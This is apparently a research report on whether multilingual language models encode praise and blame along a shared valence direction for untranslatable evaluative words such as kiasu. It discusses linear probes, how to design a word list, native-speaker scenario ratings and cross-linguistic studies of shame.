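# Testing whether untranslatable evaluative words share a valence direction across languages in language models

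## What it means for two words to share valence but differ in extension

Multilingual language models, which learn to predict text in many languages, represent each word as a long list of numbers. Researchers can often recover from those numbers whether a word expresses praise or condemnation. They know much less about whether models represent praise and condemnation the same way in every language, especially for evaluative words that have no translation. Such a word might express the same kind of condemnation as English "selfish" but apply to different behavior, or it might express a different kind of condemnation. Telling these cases apart requires separate measurements of how positive or negative a word is (its valence) and what it applies to (its extension).

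### Thick terms, thin terms and gap words

Philosophers divide evaluative words into thin and thick terms. A thin term, such as "good" or "wrong", evaluates with little description, so someone who hears that Max is good learns hardly anything beyond the speaker's approval of him. A thick term both evaluates and describes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling Jane courageous evaluates her positively and describes her as willing to face risk. "Selfish" evaluates negatively, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent also gives herself a certain priority over others. Many thick terms depend on a particular culture. "Chaste" has a role only where people hold a certain kind of sexual morality, and some societies may have a different concept of courage or none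 at all.

Valence is how positive or negative a word is, as rated by people or read from a model. A word's extension is the set of cases to which speakers apply it. Two words can share valence but differ in extension, as "stingy" and "cowardly" do: both are negative, but they have few cases in common. Words can also overlap in extension but differ in valence. For example, "thrifty" can fit the same shopper as "stingy", but it is positive.

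In this report, an "untranslatable" word, or gap word, is one that has no single-word equivalent in a particular other language. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) use the same strict criterion in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, counting a concept as a gap even if speakers of the other language can express it in a phrase. A word can be a gap word for English and still have an exact counterpart in a neighboring language. A gap can also close when speakers borrow the missing word, as English speakers did with *schadenfreude* from German (Majid, 2019, *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*).

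*Kiasu* is a good example of an evaluative gap word. It comes from Hokkien, a Chinese language that many Singaporeans speak, and literally means a fear of losing out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore's 'kiasu' culture makes FOMO look like child's play* (2019), Singaporeans use it for any sort of competitive, stingy or selfish behavior. It is kiasu to stand in line for hours just because there is a gift at the end, or to claim a table in a crowded food court with a packet of tissues before buying a meal. Dictionary.com's entry *kiasu* glosses it as self-serving, competitive, or greedy, but none of these adjectives fits both cases well. It would be odd to call the person in the gift line selfish, because they take nothing from anybody.

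The valence of *kiasu* is mostly negative. Singapore's National Library Board links the word with greed and zero-sum thinking but adds that some Singaporeans credit the attitude with advancing the country through determination and diligence. According to Lim's *Where the word kiasu came from and how it spread*, the word was once confined to Singapore army slang. It has since entered Singapore English, so a language model may have learned it partly from English explanations, which makes it more useful as an illustration than as a test item.

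### How a model represents a word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common English word is often one token, while a rare word may take four or five. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of steps called layers, using the surrounding tokens each time. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state.

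To get a single hidden state for each emotion adjective, Jung and colleagues placed it in the same short sentence ("I am X", or its Korean counterpart) and averaged the hidden states of its tokens if the tokenizer had split it. They also tried several layers. The choice of layer matters when comparing languages because, in the Llama 3 model examined in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), sentences from each of five languages occupied their own region in the early layers and converged toward the middle layers, though Japanese and Korean converged only in part.

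Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, so that every word was a point on a graph. "Stingy" is at the bottom left, "generous" at the bottom right, "cowardly" at the top left, and "brave" at the top right. Moving right goes from condemnation to praise, while moving up goes from words about money to words about danger. The horizontal line is then a valence direction, because position along it tracks valence. We can find any word's valence by dropping a perpendicular from its point to the line and seeing where it lands, regardless of how high the point is.

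Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the valence direction may depend on all of them. The usual tool for finding it is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights until the sums match known labels, and the fitted weights define a direction. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes the textbook method as fitting a linear classifier to the hidden states of thousands of labeled positive and negative sentences. Under the linear representation hypothesis, models encode high-level concepts as directions, so a single direction should capture valence, though this isn't guaranteed. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues in 2024 that found a single direction for positive and negative sentiment across tasks.

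Two directions can then be compared by cosine similarity, which runs from -1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For directions u and v it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If the English valence direction is (1, 0) and the Spanish one is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Measured cosines can be much lower. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports 0.47 between English and Spanish and 0.16 between English and French, or angles of roughly 62 and 81 degrees. In a space of many hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart, so even 0.16 may be more than chance. It is still far from a shared direction, unless noise in the two estimates has lowered the figure.

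### A working model and four hypotheses

These pieces fit into one equation for the hidden state of a word w in a language L, at a fixed layer:

h(w, L) = m_L + a_w v_L + B_L d_w + e

- m_L is the language average, the mean hidden state of words in language L. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) computes a "language vector" in much this way.
- a_w is a single number, the amount of valence in the word: positive for praise, negative for condemnation, near zero for a neutral word.
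- v_L is the valence direction in language L. By convention it has length one and points toward praise; otherwise one could double a_w, halve v_L and change nothing.
- d_w is the descriptive content of the word, a list of numbers for features such as whether the word concerns money or involves a fear of losing out. The matrix B_L turns those features into a position in the hidden-state space of language L.
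- e is the remainder: everything else that moves the hidden state, including how common the word is, how the tokenizer splits it, and noise.

A two-dimensional example shows why the terms need separating. Suppose English and Hokkien share the valence direction (1, 0), but the English average is (5, 1) and the Hokkien average is (-4, 2). "Cruel" has valence -2 and a descriptive part of (0, 3), which puts it at (3, 4). *Kiasu* has valence -1 and a descriptive part of (0, -2), which puts it at (-5, 0). The cosine similarity between the two words is -0.6, and subtracting each language's average first changes it only to about -0.5. The words look opposed by this measure, even though both have negative valence along the same direction.

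Overall similarity between words is therefore a poor guide to shared valence. Jung and colleagues found that gap words were less similar to their nearest neighbor in the other language than ordinary words were in 94% of Korean-to-English comparisons and 97% of English-to-Korean ones. A difference in either description or valence could produce that result, because the similarity score mixes the two.

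Fitting the equation also can't separate a_w v_L from B_L d_w if the two terms vary together across the sampled words. If every positive word is about generosity and every negative one about greed, for example, a probe that seems to find valence may have found a direction for giving things away. Separating the terms requires a suitable choice of words.

Four hypotheses about gap words follow from the equation.

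1. Languages share the valence direction, so v_L is the same v everywhere, but the descriptive content d_w of a gap word matches no single word in the other language. On this hypothesis a probe fitted to English words would correctly place *kiasu* on the negative side, while no English word would come close to it in description.
2. Languages share both. The gap is then only a gap in the dictionary, and inside the model *kiasu* has the same content as some English word, perhaps "greedy". This could happen because the two words really are near-equivalents, or because the model has learned *kiasu* badly and flattened it into something familiar.
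3. The valence direction itself differs by language. English words might line up from bad to good along one line and Hokkien words along another, so that a probe fitted to English would misplace *kiasu* along with ordinary, easily translated Hokkien words.
4. Valence and description interact, and no separate term a_w v_L exists. The best one can write is h(w, L) = m_L + f_L(a_w, d_w) + e, where the function f_L does not split into a sum. On the graph paper, the step from blame to praise might point east for words about money and north for words about danger.

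Researchers can check hypothesis 4 within a single language by fitting a probe to words about money and testing it on words about danger. It is worth checking early because an interaction can look like a difference between languages. If the English list has more words about money and the Hokkien list has more words about danger, the interaction will make the two fitted directions differ even if the model handles both languages the same way.

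Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation in a thick term can be separated from the description. Separabilists hold that the two are distinct components that can, at least in principle, be separated, while inseparabilists hold that they are irreducibly fused. The first three hypotheses apply the separabilist view to hidden states and the fourth does not, but a finding about hidden states would not by itself settle what the words mean.

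### Evidence from human vocabularies

Hypothesis 1 is plausible for human language largely because of a study of emotion words in 2,474 languages from 20 language families, *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019). The study relied on colexification, which occurs when one word expresses two concepts, as English "funny" means both humorous and odd. As *From Text to Thought* explains, this often happens when speakers perceive the two concepts as similar, so the frequency of colexification can serve as a measure of closeness in meaning. Persian has one word, *ænduh*, for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in Dagestan, has one word for both grief and anxiety.

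Jackson and colleagues used a database of such cases to build a network of 24 emotion concepts for each language family. The more languages in a family used one word for two concepts, the stronger the link between them. An algorithm then sorted the concepts in each network into clusters. To compare two families, they used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two sets of clusters agree no more than expected by chance and approaches 1 when they agree closely. The average across pairs of families was 0.09, or 0.22 when they kept only the comparisons that held up against random reshuffling. For example, anxiety clustered with fear in Tai-Kadai languages but with grief and regret in Austroasiatic ones. Geographically closer families agreed somewhat more.

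To look for common structure, the researchers asked 200 online participants to rate the emotion concepts on six dimensions, including valence, activation (how much bodily arousal an emotion involves) and dominance. They tested how well the ratings predicted which cluster a concept fell into, then dropped each dimension in turn and measured how much the fit worsened on a standard statistical score. Dropping valence worsened the score by 323.50 points on average, and dropping activation worsened it by 208.76. No other dimension made a difference of more than 36 points. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families for which the analysis worked, and activation was the best in the other six. Positive and negative emotions seldom shared a cluster, though some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

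That roughly fits hypothesis 1, with valence stable while the rest of the meaning varies. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, reran the comparison of clusters with 62 emotion concepts and 1,028 language varieties and again found low average agreement (0.16). They did not confirm the 2019 study's claim that emotion words vary more than color words. Jackson and colleagues had found an agreement of 0.35 for color, but Tjuka and colleagues found 0.14 with a longer list of colors. They did not retest the role of valence, which still rests on the original analysis and on ratings that cover only 20 of the 24 terms, according to Concepticon's *Concept list Jackson 2019 24*.

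Shared words show which concepts speakers are willing to put under one label, and they can be compared across far more languages than anyone could survey by interview. But Majid, in a commentary published alongside the study, raises several doubts. Much of what linguists know about small languages comes from word lists, which fieldworkers may have collected through a third language, and that kind of translation badly distorts emotion words. Persian speakers, who use one word for grief and regret, may also have one broader concept that English speakers divide, rather than two concepts that share a word. Finally, the way people sort emotions in speech may not match what they feel.

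The study applied a single set of valence ratings to every language family, so it could show that those ratings predict clusters in many families but could not measure the valence of a particular word in a particular language. It also started from a fixed list of concepts. The study's example of a word with no direct English translation is German *Sehnsucht*, a strong desire for an alternative life. Such a word can enter the network only as a rendering of a concept already on the list. The evidence for common valence therefore comes from concepts that translators thought they could match, and extending it to evaluative gap words is a reasonable guess.

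The remaining limit is that Jackson and colleagues used valence to mean how pleasant an emotion is to feel, which differs from praise and blame. Grief is unpleasant, but saying that a widow grieves doesn't condemn her. *Schadenfreude* is pleasant to feel, and most people think worse of those who feel it. The two kinds of valence are probably related. In *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) found that the most central concepts in their network of emotion words were "good", "want", "bad" and "love", of which "good" and "bad" are thin terms. A test of thick terms still needs ratings of approval and disapproval, collected for the words themselves.

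The test also needs a measure of extension, which colexification does not provide. An outsider who knows that *ænduh* covers both grief and regret does not know which regrets a Persian speaker would call *ænduh*, or whether regret over a missed train would count.

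## Choosing words with and without translations

A badly chosen word list can produce almost any of these results by itself. If a researcher collects twenty gap words, all negative, and a probe fitted to English puts every one on the negative side, this could mean that the languages share a valence direction or that the model places every unfamiliar word on the negative side. The researcher can distinguish these explanations only by including positive gap words too. Korean has both kinds. *EVOKE* (Jung, Shin and Bergen, 2026), a parallel list of Korean and English emotion words, glosses *han* as unresolved resentment, grief and anger, and *chŏng* as a lasting affection based on closeness.

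### Four groups of words

The list needs close translation pairs, such as English "brave" and Spanish *valiente*, to test whether a probe carries over from one language to the other. If a probe fitted to English misplaces *valiente*, the two languages may have different valence directions (hypothesis 3), and the same failure on a gap word wouldn't show that its lack of a translation was the cause. The pairs also provide a baseline, which is needed because a probe never transfers perfectly. The useful measure is how much worse the probe does on gap words than on translatable words of similar valence.

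Each gap word should be listed with its nearest equivalents in the other language. For *kiasu* these might be "greedy", "competitive" and "selfish". The equivalents help to check hypothesis 2, that the model gives the gap word the same content as some familiar word. If *kiasu* is as close to "greedy" as *valiente* is to "brave", the model may be treating *kiasu* and "greedy" as synonyms, and a shared valence would be unsurprising.

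Descriptive words with the same valence as the thick terms guard against a different mistake, which is to take a shared direction for pleasantness as a shared direction for praise. Calling a day "sunny" is positive but doesn't express approval of anyone's conduct. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, call such words value-associated and show that a standard sentiment dictionary can't tell them from thick terms. On its scale from -1 to +1, "sunny" and "honest" both score 0.76, "young" and "diligent" both score 0.32, and "moldy" and "rude" both score -0.71. If a probe transfers between languages equally well for "sunny" and "honest", the languages may share only a direction for pleasantness. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) reports that thick terms and valence-matched descriptive words also behave differently for speakers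 of English, Dutch and Italian.

Reuter and colleagues' list of 45 English adjectives is a reasonable template. It has 6 thin terms, 20 thick terms (half of them moral), 10 value-associated words and 9 plainly descriptive ones such as "wooden". The average strength of sentiment, ignoring sign, is 0.63 for the thin terms, 0.56 for the thick terms and 0.49 for the value-associated words, against 0.06 for the descriptive ones. A test across languages would need words matched on sentiment strength separately in each language, using ratings from native speakers. Researchers often carry English ratings over to other languages by translation, but that assumes valence is shared across languages, which is what the test is meant to check.

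Finally, the list needs pairs that are alike in description but opposed in valence, such as "thrifty" and "stingy". They work best in sets of four. Suppose a model gave each word just two numbers, one for valence and one for how little the person spends:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little | stingy (-1, 1) | thrifty (1, 1) |
| Spends freely | extravagant (-1, -1) | generous (1, -1) |

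A researcher who has only "stingy" and "generous" can subtract the first from the second to get (2, -2), which points halfway between praise and free spending. Subtracting "stingy" from "thrifty" gives (2, 0), which is pure valence, and so does subtracting "extravagant" from "generous". In the working equation, each of these last two subtractions removes the language average m_L and whatever description the words share, leaving a multiple of v_L plus noise. Comparing the two differences also tests hypothesis 4, under which they would point in different directions.

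Real words never match this neatly. "Thrifty" suggests managing money well, while "stingy" suggests withholding it from other people, so they differ in more than valence. These other differences would partly average out across several sets of four words on different subjects, such as the set "cautious", "cowardly", "brave" and "reckless".

Psychologists have tried to separate evaluation from description in trait words since the 1960s. *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984) builds on a 1967 study by Peabody, who left out adjectives for which he could not separate the two. In the 1984 study, ten undergraduates judged what each of 120 traits implied about a person on 55 scales. Factor analysis of the scales, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, gave factors that mixed evaluation with description until Peabody rotated them to separate the two. The method also works outside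 English. *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex Of Personality Adjectives* (2001) reports two similar descriptive dimensions, roughly assertive–unassertive and tight–loose, for terms chosen independently in English and German. *Evaluative And Descriptive Dimensions From Italian Personality Factors* (2000) takes the same approach to Italian.

However, Peabody left out adjectives such as "cruel", which have no obvious counterpart that praises the same acts. Inseparabilists would expect evaluation and description to be hardest to separate in these words, so a list made up only of sets of four would favor the separabilist hypotheses from the start.

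### Finding gap words

Multilingual wordnets, which are databases that link words in different languages to a common set of concepts, are an unreliable source of gap words. A concept may have a word in one language and a blank in the other only because the entry is incomplete, as Jung and colleagues found in a Korean wordnet. That wordnet lists no English counterpart for the Korean word for a safe, although "safe" and "vault" are both translations. Other databases hide real gaps by filling the blank with a loose equivalent.

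For EVOKE, two Korean–English bilinguals decided whether each word had a single-word equivalent in the other language. They consulted bilingual dictionaries in both directions and compared definitions in Korean and English monolingual dictionaries, especially when the bilingual dictionaries disagreed or when translating a word and then back gave inconsistent results. They found no English equivalent for 51 of 1,427 Korean words and no Korean equivalent for 55 of 1,399 English words, or just under 4% in each direction.

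Korean has no single word for "moody" but has a phrase for it, whereas English has neither a word nor a set phrase for *taptaphada*, the discomfort of having one's expectations frustrated by another person's behavior or by the situation. Both count as gap words under the strict criterion, but a list should record the difference, because models that treat "moody" like an ordinary word might not treat *taptaphada* that way.

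Most of the translatable words don't have a one-to-one match either. Korean words in EVOKE have 1.61 English equivalents on average, and *uulhata* has six: "depressed", "dismal", "gloomy", "low", "down" and "blue". *Pukkŭrŏpta* can mean either "shy" or "shameful", which express different degrees of condemnation. The words in a close translation pair should therefore share a main sense, and neither should have a second sense with a different valence.

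### Why a paraphrase is a poor substitute

When a word has no equivalent in another language, one could compare it with a phrase in that language that describes its meaning. In KU News' *Researcher examines the ties between language and emotion*, Hoemann, who long kept a database of "untranslatable" emotion words, points out that we can describe a situation and ask whether someone has ever felt that way, though a single word is more efficient.

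A paraphrase contains evaluative words of its own. In the literal gloss of *kiasu*, both "fear" and "losing" are negative on their own, and the dictionary definition of *taptaphada* contains "dissatisfied" and "uncomfortable". A probe that classifies these phrases as negative may only be detecting those words, which reflect the paraphraser's judgment of the gap word. A phrase also has more tokens than a word, so averaging their hidden states includes tokens such as "of" and "when". The test would be fairer if translatable words were paraphrased too. If replacing "sad" with a definition produces as large a shift as replacing a gap word does, the shift comes from the paraphrasing.

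In back-translation, a common check on candidate equivalents, one person translates a word and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used translation and back-translation in *One Model, Many Morals* to carry an English dictionary of moral words into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The method catches careless matches, but it can also reject good translations and accept loose ones. The Korean word *uulhata* could be translated as "gloomy" and come back as a different Korean word, even though "gloomy" is a good translation. A gap word can pass the check if both translators use the same conventional but loose equivalent. And a list that starts in English will never contain a Korean gap word, however carefully people translate it. Bilinguals therefore have to compare definitions and uses, starting from native word lists in both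 languages.

Machine translation of whole passages works better than these problems suggest. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had a language model translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. The posts and their translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, and classifiers detected moral themes almost as well in Polish as in English. But a post makes its moral point with many words, so the point can survive even when the translator only approximates one of them. Skórski found that slang and dialect often had to be paraphrased in this way. Text written by native speakers still seems to matter for the finer vocabulary of feeling. Deas, Turcan and colleagues (2024), in *MASIVE*, collected Reddit posts with over 1,000 different terms for feelings in each of English and Spanish, and trained models to fill in the missing term. Their machine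 translation experiments showed that native speakers' text was vital to good performance.

### How gap words look inside Korean–English models

The gap-word study by Jung and colleagues is the closest existing work to the test this list is for. They took adjectives from EVOKE that native speakers had accepted in both "I am X" and "I feel X", and used "I am X" to obtain the hidden states. They kept ordinary words only if EVOKE gave a single equivalent in the other language. That left 209 Korean and 235 English words with translations, plus 19 Korean and 27 English gap words.

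Requiring words to fit "I feel X" makes sense for emotions, but it excludes much of the vocabulary of praise and blame. EVOKE gives "mean" as an example of an excluded word, because "I feel mean" sounds unnatural, and "caring" fails in the same way. Both are good examples of thick terms, so a list for testing such terms would do better with frames such as "She is X" or "That was X". The judgments about which words fit EVOKE's frames are also somewhat unreliable. Agreement between annotators on acceptability averaged 0.73 for Korean and 0.58 for English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and only about a tenth of the words had more than one annotator.

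Jung and colleagues used models trained only on Korean and English. From 19 combinations of model and layer, they selected the ten that best separated true translation pairs from mismatched ones. They prepared the hidden states in four ways: leaving them unchanged, compressing each to 256 numbers, rotating one language's words to bring known translation pairs as close together as possible, and combining compression with rotation. They repeated this for 100 random divisions of the ordinary words into a training set and a test set, which gave 10 × 4 × 100 = 4,000 embedding spaces for each source language.

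In every space they measured how close each gap word and each ordinary test word was to its nearest neighbor in the other language. Plain cosine similarity has a known defect here, since some words are close to nearly everything. They corrected for it with a score called CSLS:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and its ten nearest words in the other language, and r(y) is the same average for y. A word that is close to many words in the other language has a high r and loses most of its advantage.

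The researchers summarized each space by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen gap word has a lower score than a randomly chosen ordinary word. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't help find gap words, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The earlier figures of 94% (Korean to English) and 97% (English to Korean) are the shares of spaces with an AUC above 0.5. These percentages are weaker evidence than they sound, because a space counts even if its AUC is 0.51 and the 4,000 spaces all reuse the same few dozen gap words. The researchers also picked the ten combinations because translation pairs were close together in them, which biased the comparison toward higher scores for ordinary words.

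A set of classifiers gives a better idea of the size of the effect. They combined scores from 20 configurations to predict whether each left-out word was a gap word, and reached an AUC of 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. With a probability cutoff of 0.5, they identified 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also flagged a good number of ordinary words. The Korean word they missed can mean either "enraged" or "in one's glory", and only one of those senses is a gap. The English word they missed was "lovesick", a compound of two familiar words.

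So the models do contain some trace of lexical gaps, but part of it may come from other differences between the groups, since the study reports no matching on word frequency or token count. The trace is also faint, and matching words across languages is noisy. Even for ordinary test words in the original spaces, the nearest word in the other language was the correct translation only about 42% of the time. Rotation lowered accuracy to 16 to 18% on new pairs, despite about 99% accuracy on the pairs used to fit it. A bilingual speaker is therefore a better source for the nearest equivalent of a gap word than the model's nearest neighbor.

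The table of words about money shows how completely such a score mixes valence with description. "Stingy", at (-1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0 with both "thrifty", which has the same description but the opposite valence, and "extravagant", which has the same valence but the opposite description. If "stingy" were a gap word, its similarity score would be the same whichever of the two was its nearest neighbor. This doesn't matter for detecting gaps, as Jung and colleagues set out to do, but a test of shared valence has to measure valence on its own.

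### Replacing one sentence with many

"I am X" also gives each word only one position, which is a poor fit for the Korean adjective with two senses. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) propose representing a word by its "usage cloud", the set of hidden states recorded at that word when a model processes many real sentences containing it. Their example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which thanks someone for their hard work. They argue that its uses fall into regions that differ in register and social standing, which the English "good job" would merge into one.

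Their formal proposal uses a map that takes each use of a word to a counterpart in the other language. A good map brings the average of the first cloud close to the average of the second and keeps uses that were near neighbors near each other. They call a pair of words unalignable, for a given model and given tolerances, if no map does both.

Two sets of uses can have the same center but different internal layouts. For example, if three uses of a word lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and their counterparts lie at -1, 3 and 4, both sets average 2. But the middle use is closest to the first, while its counterpart is closest to the third use's counterpart. A gap word could relate to its nearest equivalent in the same way, with a similar average meaning but a different layout. The typical uses of *kiasu* and "greedy", for instance, might be about equally negative, while the gift line and the food-court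 table have no near counterparts among the uses of "greedy".

To rule anything out, the definition must require the map to send each use of the first word to an actual use of the second. If the map may send points anywhere in the space, one can slide the whole first cloud until its center sits on the center of the second. Sliding changes no distances within the cloud, so both conditions hold perfectly for any two words, including "cruel" and "wooden". Even with this requirement, a usage cloud records the contexts in which people wrote a word, not its extension, because writers may rarely mention some cases to which the word plainly applies.

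Hsieh and Lian also suggest a practical score, based on translating a set of sentences into the other language and back, then checking whether the distances between them keep the same rank order. Unlike ordinary back-translation, this doesn't require recovering the original wording. But the score depends on the translator, so a changed order could reflect a weak translation system rather than a mismatch between the languages.

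The cited evidence is much less direct than the definition. One source is a preliminary run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten sentences in each of 204 languages, in which language family and the amount of available data each predicted translation quality, while writing system did not. Another is a test on 96 linguistics puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on languages with no known relatives and 0.25 on South American ones, though the researchers who ran the test say that differences in available data may explain part of this gap. The third source is a case study of Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. In nine models, the internal activity pattern for Yami was closest to the patterns for related languages. But languages with more training text available also tended to be farther from Yami (a correlation of 0.88 between distance and the logarithm of corpus size), so scarce data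 may explain much of the grouping. Fine-tuning neurons that a standard method had marked as language-specific gave no demonstrated advantage over fine-tuning randomly chosen ones.

These results concern whole languages, and none tests a single word's usage cloud against the two conditions, so the claim that some words are unalignable in principle remains a hypothesis. Usage clouds are still a sensible way to collect data for gap words, because a researcher can separate a word's senses and see how much its valence varies between uses.

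### Screening out words the model does not know

All of this assumes the model has learned the word. If it hasn't, the word's hidden state may resemble nothing in the other language, which could be mistaken for a gap in meaning. It may also resemble a common negative word that appears in similar sentences, which could be mistaken for shared valence.

A single quiz question is not enough to check whether a model understands a word. In *Characterizing and Evaluating Working Emotion Vocabularies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Deas, Perez Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested models on English and Spanish terms for feelings with three tasks: naming the feeling a text expresses, writing a text that expresses a given feeling, and deciding whether a term refers to a feeling. Success on one task did not necessarily predict success on another, and the models understood some terms much better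 than others.

The same tasks would suit evaluative gap words with small changes. For *kiasu*, a model might have to choose the word for a described incident, write a new incident that fits it, and distinguish it from invented words. Native speakers would then judge the answers. The pass mark should depend on whether the model applies the word to the right cases, not on whether it treats the word as negative. Otherwise the screen would keep only words whose valence the model already gets right, and the probe would find shared valence because of that selection.

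Translatable words have to pass the same screen, or the test will compare well-known gap words with a mix of well-known and poorly known translatable ones. But the gap words most likely to pass are those that, like *kiasu*, the model may have learned partly from English, so researchers should publish the words that failed along with those that passed, and note which have already entered English.

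## Asking native speakers where a word applies

People who grew up using the word *kiasu* have to judge which incidents it applies to, because asking the model would make the test circular. A model that treats *kiasu* as a synonym for "greedy" would leave out the person who waits hours for a gift, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the two words cover the same cases. The model's valence score comes from the same training, so one mistake could distort both measurements.

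Dictionaries can't replace native speakers, because a definition covers only a few typical uses. EVOKE's acceptability judgments don't help either, since they concern whether a word fits a sentence rather than whether it applies to an incident. The test needs a fixed set of described incidents and, for each one, the share of native speakers who would use the word.

### Writing the scenarios

Each scenario should say what someone did and why, without evaluative words such as "grasping" that would suggest the answer. The scenarios should also vary the features that might matter, in every combination. Here is a small invented set for *kiasu*:

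| | Leaves less for other people | Takes nothing from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid of missing out | claims a food-court table before buying a meal | waits for hours to get a free gift |
| Not afraid of missing out | spreads bags over a table out of carelessness | waits for hours to keep a friend company |

If Singaporeans apply *kiasu* to both cases in the top row, and English speakers apply "selfish" to both cases in the left column, the food-court table is the only case where both words apply. The pattern also shows that *kiasu* depends on the motive and "selfish" on the effect on other people. With only the two top cases, a researcher couldn't tell whether *kiasu* requires a fear of missing out or covers any long wait and any claimed table.

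Researchers who write all the scenarios themselves tend to vary the features that matter in their own language. They can avoid this by first asking speakers of each language for features. In *Mapping the everyday concept of disgust in five cultures*, 517 participants listed whatever came to mind about disgust, including its causes and physical effects. Another 653 then judged how typical each of 63 features was of disgust in their own culture, and the five groups differed in which features mattered and how typical they were. For an evaluative gap word, speakers of both languages could list features in the same way, and each group could then write half of the scenarios.

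### Rating the word and the case separately

The test should include separate valence ratings for the word and the incident. Native speakers could rate the word by saying how much approval or disapproval a person expresses by using it. Asking separately how pleasant the word is would help distinguish praise from mere pleasantness. Native speakers would rate the incident by reading the scenario without the word and saying how good or bad the conduct was. A separate group should rate the incidents, because someone who has just called an act selfish will probably rate it as worse.

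Without ratings of how bad each incident is, a moral disagreement can look like a difference in meaning. Suppose people in one city see nothing wrong with reserving a table with a packet of tissues. They may therefore refuse to call it selfish, even if they use "selfish" as everyone else does. With the ratings, a researcher can compare the two languages on incidents that both groups consider about equally bad.

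### An invented example of overlap

Suppose researchers write 40 scenarios and count a word as applying to a scenario if more than half of the speakers of its language say that it does. Term A, from one language, applies to 20 scenarios. Term B, from another, applies to 24, and both apply to 12. At least one term then applies to 20 + 24 - 12 = 32 scenarios. A common measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the shared cases by this total:

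overlap = 12/32 = 0.375

On a valence scale from -3 (strong condemnation) to +3 (strong praise), speakers rate term A at -1.8 on average and term B at -1.7. The two words are about equally negative but apply to noticeably different cases, as hypothesis 1 predicts for a gap word and its nearest equivalent.

Terms A and B share 12 scenarios, no more than we would expect if the two words were unrelated. Term B applies to 60% of all the scenarios, and 60% of term A's 20 cases is 12. Within this set, knowing that term A applies doesn't help us predict whether term B does.

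This result depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. If they added 40 incidents to which neither word applies, such as someone buying bread, the overlap would still be 0.375. But the number of shared cases expected by chance would fall from 12 to 6, and the two words would look related. Researchers should therefore choose the scenarios before they see any judgments, and report that expected number along with the overlap.

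Researchers also need to know how well speakers of the same language agree. They can split the speakers of term A's language into two random halves and compare the scenarios to which each half applies the word. Suppose each half applies it to 20 scenarios. If they share 18, their overlap is 18/22, or about 0.82, and the overlap of 0.375 between the two languages is low by comparison. If they share only 12, their overlap is 12/28, or about 0.43, and the two languages agree almost as well as one language agrees with itself. Agreement within each language sets a noise ceiling, the highest agreement that two measurements could show given how unreliable each is. Smaller groups give noisier results, so the comparison between languages should use halves too.

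The majority rule also discards information, because it treats a scenario that 51% of speakers accept the same as one that 95% accept. Correlating the percentages across the 40 scenarios would keep that information.

The valence figures need the same care. If 40 people rated each word and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.1 would run from about -0.3 to 0.5. To judge whether the words have "the same valence", researchers should decide in advance how large a difference matters. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show that the valence is the same, since a very small study would rarely find one.

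### "Shame" and its translations

Psychologists have used scenarios like these mostly on words that dictionaries treat as equivalents. Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018), in *Shame as a Culture-Specific Emotion Concept*, compared English "shame" with Spanish *vergüenza* and with *nanakedu* in Malayalam, a language of southern India. In their first study, 36 students in each language read six short stories and rated how much shame, guilt and sadness the main character would feel, from 0 to 7. In three stories he failed without doing anything immoral, for example by belching in a formal meeting. In the other three he cheated a client, stole jewelry, or refused to give his best friend money in an emergency. The mean ratings were as follows:

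| Word | Non-moral failures | Moral failures |
|---|---|---|
| "shame" | 5.32 | 4.92 |
| *vergüenza* | 5.52 | 2.46 |
| *nanakedu* | 4.12 | 1.19 |
| "guilt" | 2.06 | 5.75 |
| *culpa* | 1.92 | 5.02 |
| *kuttabodham* | 0.98 | 4.52 |

All three words for shame fit the belch, but only the English one fits the theft about as well as it fits the belch. The words for guilt serve as a control. Malayalam speakers gave somewhat lower ratings throughout, but all three guilt words show the same contrast between the two kinds of story. So the low scores for *vergüenza* and *nanakedu* on moral failures don't come from a general reluctance to give high ratings.

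They also don't come from a more lenient view of the conduct. Ten raters had judged how immoral each story was, also from 0 to 7, and the moral failures averaged 4.77 in English, 5.11 in Spanish and 5.62 in Malayalam. Malayalam speakers used their word for shame the least, even though the conduct was judged most harshly in Malayalam.

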